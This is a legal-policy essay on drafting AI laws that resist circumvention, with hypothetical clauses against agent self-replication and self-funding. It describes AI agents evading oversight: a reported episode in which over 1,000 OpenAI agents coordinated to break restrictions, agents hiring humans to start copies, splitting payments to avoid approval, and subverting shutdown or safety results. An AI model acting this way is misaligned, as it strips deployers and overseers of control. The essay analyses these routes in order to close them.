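SB 53 counts computing power in a similar way. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Without this clause, a developer could stop the official training run just below the threshold and do the rest under another name.

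The clause is less clear about *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model has its own training run, and the definition doesn't plainly add the computing power that went into the large one. To address such gaps, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

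### AI output used in the European Union

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024 with duties that apply in stages, can cover companies outside the EU. Its Recital 22 says that, "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", the Act should cover foreign providers and deployers who intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. Recitals explain a law's aims but are not rules. The rule is in Article 2, which applies if the output "is used in the Union", whether or not anyone intended that. A company in Singapore that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon is therefore covered, even if all its servers are in Asia.

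The recital is still useful because a court can use it to see what the rule is for. Steve Suarez wanted Canada's government to add this kind of sentence to its notes on tax losses.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways firms might reduce their duties under the Act. They call this "avoision", an existing word for behaviour between avoidance and evasion. They included a strategy only if it complied with the letter of the Act, went against its aims and saved the firm money. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Open violation is much riskier, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

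They sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to the firm:

1. In the first tier, the firm tries to stay outside the Act's scope. For example, an AI system abroad could send its output to a human reviewer, also abroad, who makes the final decision about a person in the EU. The firm would argue that only the human's decision was used in the Union.
2. In the second, the firm claims an exemption. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a firm might structure commercial work as research. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.
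3. In the third, the firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter category. General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry extra duties. A developer could distil a smaller model that stays below this threshold but performs almost as well.

The first example is a way around the anti-circumvention rule itself, but it might fail because a court could find that a reviewer who approves everything adds nothing to the AI system's output. Yew and colleagues admit that some of their strategies may prove implausible once courts interpret the Act.

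They based their taxonomy on an analysis of the text and did not observe firms doing these things. They found little documentation of such behaviour so far and relied heavily on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified". This makes it plausible that AI firms would also look for alternatives that fall outside the rules, but it doesn't show how many will.

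To close the gaps, Yew and colleagues suggest stating that the Act still covers a system when a firm adds a layer of human review or ordinary software. They would also use technical standards to tighten the exemptions, and consider having independent assessors judge a system's risk. The first suggestion is a targeted rule against one known way around the Act, so it would work only until firms found another.

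### Companies set up to escape liability

A company can also accept a duty but arrange to have no money when someone sues. California legislators tried to prevent this in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. One clause would have required courts to disregard corporate form if affiliated companies had organised themselves to avoid liability. This clause concerned who would pay, whereas SB 53 counts affiliates to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

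Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, a milder law, followed a year later. The law firm ZwillGen lists several requirements that SB 53 left out, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

Ohio's House Bill 469, one of the state bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood and property, is more detailed. A committee held hearings in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, but had not sent the bill to the full House by April 2026. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the 2025–26 session ends.

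Courts sometimes *pierce the corporate veil*, which means making a company's owners pay what the company owes. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, parent companies and others in control would generally be safe from this for violations of the bill. A claimant could reach them only by showing one of the following:

- someone intentionally gave an AI subsidiary or shell company too little money, in order to escape paying damages;
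- a corporate structure served to "misrepresent, obscure, or deflect liability" for harm caused by AI;
- the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

Suppose a parent company puts $5,000 into a subsidiary whose agent then loses $2 million of other people's money. The small sum is suspicious, but the first exception requires proof that the parent deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, and the third also depends on the parent's intent. Prosecutors have the same difficulty proving the intent behind a series of $9,500 deposits, although a corporate group is more likely than a shopkeeper to have left emails about its plans.

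Other parts of the bill depend less on purpose. An owner could not escape liability just by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained", a small example of judging substance over labels. Any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager would be void. Fox News reports that Missouri's House Bill 1462 would also bar AI systems from corporate roles.

The Ohio bill also attributes all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". A deployer could therefore not claim that a wallet belonged only to the agent. But the developer, the deployer and the operator may be three different people, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them. If Maya's agent runs on a model that another company developed, the wallet is presumably hers, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

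### Criminal penalties for circumvention

A much harsher bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its bans, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September 2026. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The summary's definition of superintelligence also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks.

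The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September and published its full text. The definition may have changed in the meantime. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes two kinds of banned system: one that outperforms humans in most domains and one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Neither description mentions easily modifiable systems. The bill had still not passed in November, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

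The phrase about modification is worth keeping in some form. Without it, a laboratory could build a banned system, add a restriction that anyone can remove in an afternoon, and claim that the system is lawful as delivered. American gun law addresses a similar problem by counting some kits as firearms. The word "easily" is the phrase's weak point, because a change that is easy for a laboratory with thousands of chips may be impossible for a hobbyist.

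The word "circumvent" is harder to defend. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A laboratory that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ has respected this limit, but a prosecutor might say it has circumvented the pause. HMRC generally lets British taxpayers stay just inside a precise boundary, and even a taxpayer who loses a GAAR case does not go to prison for it. Because a conviction under the bill could bring 20 years in prison, an American court might well apply the rule of lenity and limit "circumvent" to disguised violations, in which case the clause would add little to the ban.

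The structuring offence is a better model for a criminal clause because it specifies both the duty and the kind of act that is prohibited. Congress could make it a crime to divide one training run between several companies in order to stay below the threshold. The clause would not cover methods of evasion that nobody had foreseen, but developers would know what to avoid.

### Routes that the agent finds itself

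The bill's sponsors were partly reacting to the behaviour of AI agents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites an episode that became known in July, in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. But the penalties described in the bill's summary apply to a "person or entity" that attempts to circumvent the law. An agent is not a legal person, and a deployer who doesn't know about its plan has not attempted to circumvent the law.

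The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders deals with AI agents that copy or fund themselves mainly by restricting what systems are able to do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Similarly, the British draft in ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a banned system partly by its ability to "circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible for national security. It is a private member's bill, a type that Pinsent Masons say very rarely becomes law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it.

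A ban on systems with certain abilities avoids the question of whose purpose counts, because such a system is unlawful before it does anything. But this kind of ban is poorly suited to ordinary agents. Opening a second wallet takes no special ability, so banning every system that can do it would ban most useful agents.

SB 53 comes closer to regulating what a system does, but it treats circumvention as a risk to manage and report. Large developers must plan for the risk of a model they use internally "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition of an incident, a model copying its own files to a rented server without permission would count as an unauthorised transfer only if it led to death or bodily injury.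 Otherwise, the developer might still have to report it if the model had used deception to subvert the developer's controls and this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Drafters of a ban could borrow a phrase from SB 53, whose list of catastrophic risks includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be a crime such as theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". For an agent that splits its spending, the test would be whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. The agent's lack of legal personality would then not matter, but a court would still have to decide the agent's purpose.

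The Ohio bill makes whoever directed or employed an AI system responsible for any harm it causes, which would include harm from a plan the agent devised alone. This rule would not apply to Maya's second wallet, because it has harmed nobody. The drafters seem to have considered such surprises, since they defined "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that nobody specifically programmed, but the term does not appear again in the bill.

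## Which techniques would work for a ban on self-replication

Part (1) of the sample ban, which covers starting copies, leaves two obvious gaps. A person can start the copy for the agent, or the agent can start a system that is very similar to itself but not a copy. Existing AI laws and bills contain little that would close either gap, so a legislature would have to borrow from tax and firearms law.

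### A person starts the copy

Suppose Maya's translation agent hires a stranger, Leo, through an online job site. It sends him its files with step-by-step instructions and pays him $50. Leo rents a server in his own name and types the command that starts a copy of the agent. Maya is the named person under the ban but knows nothing about this. On a literal reading, nobody has broken the ban, because Leo is not an AI agent and the agent did not start the copy.

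A court could instead look at the substance. Whether a second copy is running is a fact that a judge can compare with the rule, and Leo did little more than type a command. But the authorities would need to see the steps together, with no equivalent of a tax return to start from. If the ban carried a criminal penalty, a court might read "start" narrowly under the rule of lenity. Legislators could prevent that reading by forbidding an agent to start a copy "or cause a person to start one". If the law also attributed the agent's conduct to its deployer, Maya would be liable for the breach.

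That would not stop Leo from doing the same for another agent. A rule modelled on straw-purchase law would apply to him directly. Before renting out a server, the hosting company would have to ask whether the customer will run an AI agent on it, whether an agent requested this, and who approved it. Knowingly giving a false answer would be an offence. As in *Abramski*, it should be an offence even if Maya would have approved, because the question is meant to ensure that somebody asks her.

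The hosting company can act as the gatekeeper as long as Leo rents the server. The rule also needs an intermediary whom the authorities can punish. A stranger in another country who did the work for $50 may have little to fear, whereas one of Maya's employees could lose their job. Proving who was behind the request is easier than in some gun cases, because investigators don't have to identify a human buyer. They only have to show that an agent made the request, which Leo's messages and payments could prove.

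It would be harder to prove what Leo knew. If the agent wrote to him as though it were a human client, he would give the hosting company a false answer that he believed was true. Legislators could borrow the "reasonable cause to believe" standard from the American offence of straw purchasing. An anonymous client who sends a ready-made package and pays in cryptocurrency might give Leo reasonable cause to believe he was working for an agent. But many freelancers don't know their legitimate clients, so under that standard some careful freelancers would probably turn down legitimate work.

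### What human approval must involve

If Maya types the command herself, the person whose approval the ban requires has started the copy. But if the agent told her only that the website needed "one more worker" and gave her a line of code to paste, she agreed to run the code and may not have known that it would start a second agent.

The IDAIS red line requires human approval and assistance. Leo assisted without approval from anyone entitled to give it. Maya assisted and arguably approved, but she didn't understand what she was approving.

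Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, considered a related part of the same red line, on AI systems that improve themselves or other systems. They drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They found that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" and, instead of defining it, recommended minimum safeguards for leading AI developers.

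One recommendation, which is close to a test of approval, is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI agents do most of the work. Developers should also not rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. The concern is that an agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment or fail to report another AI system's harmful behaviour.

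Maya cannot inspect how another company trained the model she uses, so this standard is too demanding for her. But approval could still depend on information she understands and doesn't get only from the agent. She would need to know how many copies will run, where and for how long, which accounts they can access, and how she can stop them. The hosting company could show her much of this on a confirmation page, since it knows how many servers the agent has ordered, regardless of what the agent told her.

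Requiring separate approval for every copy creates a practical problem. If the agent asks 40 times in a night, Maya will either click "yes" without reading or sleep through the requests while her website slows down. She could instead give a standing approval, such as one for up to five copies on her own account until the end of the month. But the sample ban requires approval of "that act", which a court could read as requiring approval for each copy. Drafters should therefore state that a standing approval counts if it limits the number of copies, where they can run and how long the approval lasts.

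### Bump stocks

The ban's other gap is that an agent could start a system with the same memory, goals and tools on another company's model. American courts have recently faced a similar problem with devices that are nearly machine guns or finished firearms.

The leading case on machine guns is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot each time the shooter engages the trigger. A *bump stock* replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. The recoil from each shot pushes the rifle back and releases the trigger, and the forward pressure then bumps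 the trigger against the finger again.

A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute. An ordinary person with a semi-automatic rifle manages about 60, and a professional sport shooter up to 180.

ATF had decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to fire hundreds of rounds into a festival crowd, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress proposed bans, but none became law. In 2018 ATF issued a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued to challenge the rule.

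The Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that each shot is a separate function of the trigger, because the trigger still has to reset before every shot. The bump stock only shortens the time between shots. The rifle also did not fire "automatically", because the shooter had to keep pushing it forward. ATF objected that this reading would let people evade the ban. Thomas replied that the reading did not make the law useless, since it still covered every traditional machine gun. Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire, but it had chosen to define them by the trigger.

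Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a "function of the trigger" is whatever the shooter does to begin firing. She cited the president of the National Rifle Association, who had proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934 and used it to mean a single pull. She also cited *Abramski* as a case in which the Court had refused to make a gun law easy to evade. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, conceded that the 1934 Congress would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he thought the text was clear and that Congress could amend it. ATF has since removed the bump-stock language from its rules, according to the gun website Pew Pew Tactical.

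### Gun kits

Nine months after *Cargill*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government, seven to two, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about kits of parts that people assemble into guns at home. Some sellers claimed the kits were not firearms and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

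The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that can fire a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022, an ATF rule applied this definition to some gun-parts kits. Gun makers and hobbyists argued that the Act could not cover any kit, however complete.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, tested that claim on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen the kit before built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. Gorsuch noted that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, such as calling an unassembled IKEA purchase a table. The Act also lists a starter gun, which fires blanks, as a weapon. An untrained person can convert a starter gun to fire bullets in less than an hour, and building the kit took no more work.

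Gorsuch accepted that some kits would be too incomplete to count. He compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The Court did not have to decide where the line was, because the challengers had argued that no kit could qualify.

In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that parts of the rule were unconstitutional because it drew no line for when an unfinished item counts as a firearm. ATF considers eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to decide whether someone can "readily" finish an item (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026). The list is not exhaustive, and O'Connor held that it left people guessing and gave ATF too much discretion. He also found that the rule violated the Second Amendment. His order protects only one company, Defense Distributed,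 and the members of a gun-rights group, and it covers only some of the company's products.

### What the gun cases mean for drafting

Four justices, including Gorsuch, were in the majority in both *Cargill* and *VanDerStok*, which suggests that the different outcomes were largely due to the statutes' wording. Even so, adding the words "readily converted" to a ban may not be enough. The machine-gun definition already covered weapons that someone could "readily" restore to automatic fire, and parts for converting other weapons. These words did not help ATF, because a rifle with a bump stock never becomes a weapon that fires repeatedly by a single function of the trigger.

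A phrase about conversion therefore extends a ban to unfinished versions of the forbidden thing, but not to a different thing with the same effect. An agent that runs on another company's model is not an unfinished copy, so to cover it, the ban would have to define a copy by what it does.

Definitions based on effects can easily be too broad. A limit on the rate of fire alone might have covered ordinary rifles, because some shooters can bump-fire one by hooking a finger through a belt loop. O'Connor's ruling shows the risk of the opposite approach, which lists many factors without a clear threshold. The starter gun was more useful because Congress had named it in the Act as a concrete example, and judges could compare the kit with it.

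### A functional-equivalence clause

The following clause applies these lessons to part (1) of the sample ban:

> An agent also starts a copy of itself if it causes another system to run, on any model and through any person, and that system has the agent's memory or access keys and could continue the agent's work if the agent were shut down. For example, the copy could run on another company's model.

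The clause covers the agent that Leo started, as well as an agent with the same memory running on another company's model or on a slightly retrained version of the original. It does not apply if Maya's agent asks another agent to translate one document, because the second agent could not take over the website.

The clause's scope is unclear in borderline cases, as is that of the "functional equivalent" of control in *Deans Knight*. A court would have to decide whether a two-page summary counts as the agent's memory. The clause also would not cover a retrained version that an agent started with a blank memory and new accounts. Legislators could close that gap by covering every system "of similar or greater abilities", as the IDAIS red line does, but then almost any capable agent that Maya's agent started would count as a copy.

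The clause also covers a lot of routine computing, though not stored backups, because they aren't running. Adding "or may readily be started" would cover them too, since somebody can start a typical backup within minutes, with less work than the "Buy Build Shoot" kit requires. Even without those words, the clause would apply if the agent had arranged for a backup to start automatically after a crash.

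*Load balancing* means sharing work among several servers. If Maya's agent starts three more instances of itself at a busy hour and shuts them down afterwards, each instance has the original's keys and could carry on its work. Qu and colleagues distinguish such "mere scaling" from reproduction, in which each new agent can earn money, adapt and reproduce independently. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what an agent can do, and two identical programs may differ in that only because they can use different accounts.

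*Software updates* can also count as copying. An agent may install a new version of itself and run both versions for a few minutes to keep the website online, and the clause treats the new version as a copy. An exemption for any system that replaces the old one would let an agent move to a server that Maya does not know about and delete itself from hers. Maya would then have lost control of the agent, even though there would still be only one.

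A better exemption would depend on where the new system runs and who can stop it:

> A system needs no approval if it runs on an account that the named person controls and can shut down with one command, and if no more than ten such systems run at once.

The exemption would allow a restart, extra copies during a busy hour or an update on Maya's account, but not a move to Leo's server. The limit of ten is arbitrary, and a large company would need approval for a higher one. The exemption would also need an aggregation rule, because an agent could otherwise open several accounts in Maya's name and run ten systems on each. Without the exemption, an aggregation rule would add little to part (1), since even a single copy requires approval.

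The exemption depends on a shutdown command that works reliably. Clymer and colleagues recommend that safeguards withstand agents that deliberately try to subvert them, unless strong evidence shows that the agents are trustworthy. The hosting company should therefore enforce the limit and carry out the shutdown, using settings the agent cannot change.

### Copies have to be found before anyone can stop them

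Legislators could make a general anti-avoidance rule easier to apply by stating in the ban that its purpose is to ensure that a named person can stop each agent. But undoing a breach would be harder than recalculating a tax bill, because it would mean removing every unapproved copy. Fining the offender or ruling a copy unlawful would not stop the copy, because somebody would still have to find it.

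Delay matters much more for a ban on self-replication than in tax. Suppose it takes 14 days to get an order against an agent that starts one copy a day. If the copies do not copy themselves, there will be 14 copies by then. If every copy also starts one a day, the total will double daily and reach 16,384 agents, including the original. At a running cost of a dollar an hour each, that many agents would need about $2.75 million a week, so most lineages would run out of money long before the 14 days were up. A ban on self-funding would help to keep lack of money limiting their growth.

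Even the 90 days that ATF gave owners of bump stocks would be far too long, because AI agents, unlike bump stocks, could multiply in the meantime. A panel like the one that advises on the British GAAR could still help decide whether a disputed system was a copy, but the authorities would need power to suspend the system first. They would also need a quick way to reverse mistakes, because the suspended system might be running a lawful business.

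Clymer and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, in which agents copy themselves onto the internet, obtain resources and keep improving, and might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. They call their scenarios for rapid self-improvement speculative, but if an escaped agent did improve this way, anyone acting late would face a more capable agent as well as more copies. They therefore emphasize prevention, with security strong enough to keep AI systems from taking their own software out of a developer's computers. They expected that defending this software against the most capable attackers would take years.

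A copy is easier to stop if it sends its requests to a model on another company's servers, because that company can cut off its access wherever the copy is running. This does not work on a copy with its own downloaded model. The authorities could also require the deployer to hand over the agent's logs, which may list the servers it has used. That would help with Maya, but not with a deployer whom nobody can identify.

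### Hosting companies as gatekeepers

Hosting companies are in the best position to ask about a copy before it starts and to shut it down afterwards, because they know which account rents each server and how the customer pays. Qu and colleagues list identity checks and other measures against automated accounts among the main obstacles to agents that operate for long periods without human help. An agent can get around these checks by recruiting someone like Leo, but then the company at least has a person's name.

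Hosting companies may not want to ask who their customers are, because they lose a customer each time they refuse one. A gun dealer who ignores the rules can lose their licence, and hosting companies would need a comparable penalty. Qu and colleagues also report that some services already accept cryptocurrency for computing power and model access. If one country required identity checks, an agent could rent from a company in another country that did not. A ban would therefore work better if the main hosting countries adopted similar rules.

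A hosting company would find it easier to question Leo than to recognise a similar system. It could compare file fingerprints to find exact copies, but even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint. It may also be unable to see what customers run on their servers, and reading every customer's data would be a serious intrusion. Questioning customers and keeping their answers is less intrusive and gives investigators a record if a copy later causes trouble.

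AI developers that run agents on their own computers have no outside company to question them. Clymer and colleagues want such developers to monitor how agents use computing power, limit what experiments can use, and have a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. They warn that an agent could compromise the servers, and staff would not know what was running. They compare this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. After such a compromise, a developer's own records would be poor evidence that no copy existed.

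Privately owned hardware creates a similar gap outside the laboratories. If Leo runs the copy on his home computer, there is no rental company to question him. The company that supplies the model still could, unless Leo has downloaded one. Gun regulators face the same problem with homemade weapons. New York has a law meant to stop 3D printers from making guns, but All3DP's *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun* points to a legal distinction much like the one O'Connor found too vague. Software that blocked unapproved agents on home computers would likewise need a precise definition of a copy.

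The gap may matter less than it appears, because Leo can unplug his own computer and an agent would probably need rented servers to run thousands of copies. But a single home computer could store the files and passwords needed to restart the agent, so Leo's could start new copies the day after hosting companies removed every rented one.

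## Which techniques would work for a ban on self-funding

Part (2) of the sample ban requires a named person's approval before an agent may control money that pays for its own operation, except for spending under $500 a week. An agent could get around this by splitting its spending or having somebody else hold the money.

### How agents hold and spend money

The simplest way for an agent to pay is from its deployer's bank account. The bank knows who the customer is and can stop the payments. Spending from a cryptocurrency wallet requires only its key, and a program can create a new wallet in moments without anyone's permission. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet through the cryptocurrency's own system.

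Payment standards now let programs pay for online services directly. Under one of them, x402, a server answers a request with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Qu and colleagues cite x402 and Google's AP2 as examples of how payments could go through without a human.

*Automaton*, a Conway Research project from February 2026, combines these pieces. The free software creates a wallet when an agent first starts, then runs the agent for as long as it has credits. When credits run low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when its credits reach zero. A successful agent can start a "child" and put money in the child's own wallet. Conway also rents servers to agents, which can pay in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar.

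Conway describes this as the first AI that can "earn its own existence", but its project page gives no figures for what any automaton has earned. The software also has a command that lets the creator add money, so an automaton that has run for months hasn't necessarily covered its own costs. The project is better evidence of how easily someone can give an agent a wallet, since setup requires only a name, a first instruction and the creator's wallet address.

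Other evidence of earnings is also thin. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would just cover the running costs of an agent at $168 a week, and the agent would not need approval under the sample ban.

### Eight payments of $450

Suppose Maya now has the original translation agent and four copies that she has approved. In one week, the five agents make eight payments of $450 each for servers and model calls, a total of $3,600, without her approval. The original agent makes four of the payments, two from one wallet and one from each of two others. Each copy makes one payment from its own wallet. The amount that needs approval depends on which payments the law adds together.

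| Payments that the law adds together | Largest weekly total | Spending that needs approval | What a payment company would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450 | $0 | The amount of each payment |
| Those from the same wallet | $900 | $900 | The wallet's other payments that week |
| Those by the same agent | $1,800 | $1,800 | Every wallet the agent controls |
| Those by all of one deployer's agents | $3,600 | $3,600 | Every agent Maya runs, and what each pays through other companies |

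The sample ban refers to spending "a week", so Maya could hardly argue that the limit applies to each payment separately. But the ban doesn't specify whose weekly spending counts, and she could plausibly argue that each wallet or agent has its own limit.

Although a total for each wallet is easy to calculate from a public blockchain, which shows every transfer, it is nearly useless because an agent can use a new wallet for every payment. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) describes how North Korean hackers used more than 125,000 wallets, among other methods, to launder the proceeds of a $1.46 billion theft.

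To calculate a total for each agent, somebody must know which wallets belong to it. Automatons register under ERC-8004, a public identity standard, which could help. But an agent trying to avoid the limit could register twice or not at all. Copies would also count separately. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. Twenty such copies could each spend $450 a week, or $9,000 in total, without approval.

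Only a total for each deployer therefore covers all of Maya's spending. It applies whatever she or her agents intended, unlike the structuring offence in section 5324, and it requires her only to approve the spending. But no payment company can calculate this total from its own records if her agents also pay through other companies. Banks have the same problem with cash that a customer deposits at other banks.

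Drafters could put part of the duty on the companies that receive the money. A hosting company knows which account each payment is for, so it could count eight payments from eight wallets towards one account as a single payment, much as an American car dealer must add up cash instalments for one car. An agent could then rent from eight hosting companies instead, but that is more trouble than creating eight wallets.

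The wording needs two smaller changes. If the limit applies to a calendar week, an agent can spend $499 on Sunday and another $499 on Monday, so the limit should apply to any seven consecutive days. If two of Maya's agents pay each other's bills, neither is paying for "its own operation", so the ban should cover payments for any agent with the same deployer.

### What payment companies must find out about their users

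A total for each deployer requires somebody to connect Maya with her agents' wallets. Recent stablecoin rules would do this only for some users.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 subjects approved stablecoin issuers to the same kinds of money-laundering rules as banks. It takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, finished its main rules for issuers in October 2026, but *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* notes that they leave money laundering to a separate rulemaking.

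FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sets out an April proposal on that subject. Issuers would have to monitor their customers, keep information on the beneficial owners of company customers, and record transfers of $3,000 or more. Each of Maya's $450 payments is far below that amount, but their total is above it. These duties would begin 12 months after a final rule is published, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* (2026).

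Most stablecoin users are not the issuer's customers, because they get their coins from an exchange or from each other. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that under a June proposal issuers would have to identify only their direct customers. The agencies considered a wider duty unfeasible. Issuers also would not have to report suspicious transactions between other users. If people pay Maya's agent in stablecoins they bought on an exchange, the issuer would not have to identify Maya.

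FATF's standards and the EU's rules for crypto companies both require exchanges to identify their customers. But an agent can keep its money in an *unhosted wallet*, which no company manages and to which only the user has the key. If the agent pays a hosting company directly from that wallet, no exchange is involved. FATF says its standards generally put duties on intermediaries, not on people who pay each other directly.

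US officials once planned to cover part of this gap. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021) would have required banks and money services businesses to report transactions with unhosted wallets that exceeded $10,000, singly or in total, so it would not have covered Maya's $3,600. The government withdrew the proposal in August 2024 after strong industry opposition, according to Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has also dropped a plan to collect information on much smaller cross-border transfers, including cryptocurrency.

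An issuer can already apply a stricter check by programming a stablecoin to reject any payment unless both wallets are on an approved list. FATF describes a planned Swiss stablecoin that would work this way. Banks or similar companies would first identify the holder of each unhosted wallet. If the list also recorded who deployed each agent, the issuer could add up what Maya's agents spend and block payments over the limit until she approves. FATF warns that such lists may drive away users who want privacy. Each issuer would also see only payments in its own stablecoin, so an agent could spend $450 in each of several stablecoins unless the issuers shared their records.

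### Truth Terminal and its money

An agent might not need a wallet if someone else will pay its bills. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey created in 2024, shows how hard it can be to decide who controls an agent's money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that Ayrey let it post on X, where it inspired a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus. People donated joke cryptocurrencies to its wallet, and some now consider it the first AI millionaire.

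Humans have always held the money, however. The chatbot could only produce text and memes, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, which quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar entity. CryptoRank's *Truth Terminal Foundation brings independent AI to crypto* reports that, after a review, he found he was legally responsible for it. He then announced a foundation and a treasury, with authority to hire staff and buy computer chips. Ayrey also sold the chatbot's holdings of another joke currency, Fartcoin (Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*). In October 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* described him as still building the foundation, so it is unclear which assets it legally holds.

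Ayrey asks the chatbot what it wants and tries to carry out its wishes, so he resembles a nominee, but he can apparently refuse. If he considers each purchase of chips and agrees to it, a named person has approved the spending and the sample ban is satisfied. The result would be different if the foundation's rules obliged its directors to buy whatever the chatbot asked for, because the chatbot would then have the functional equivalent of control, as Matco did in *Deans Knight* although it lacked a majority of the votes.

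Part (2) could include this kind of control:

> An agent controls money if it can spend the money itself, or if the holder usually pays what the agent asks without making a separate decision.

Suppose Leo keeps $3,600 in his own account and pays every bill the agent sends him. Under this clause, the agent controls the money. A court could look at whether Leo ever refused a payment, whether he knew what he was paying for, and whether he could have kept the money for himself. Employees who pay hundreds of routine invoices a day might also fail this test, so their employer would need to approve a budget in advance.

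### Companies without members

A company can also hold an agent's money, and the company may have no human in charge. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already permits this. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined a program that stores data for customers, accepts bitcoin and uses it to pay for computers. To give such a program a legal form, he proposed a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

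1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any machines to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

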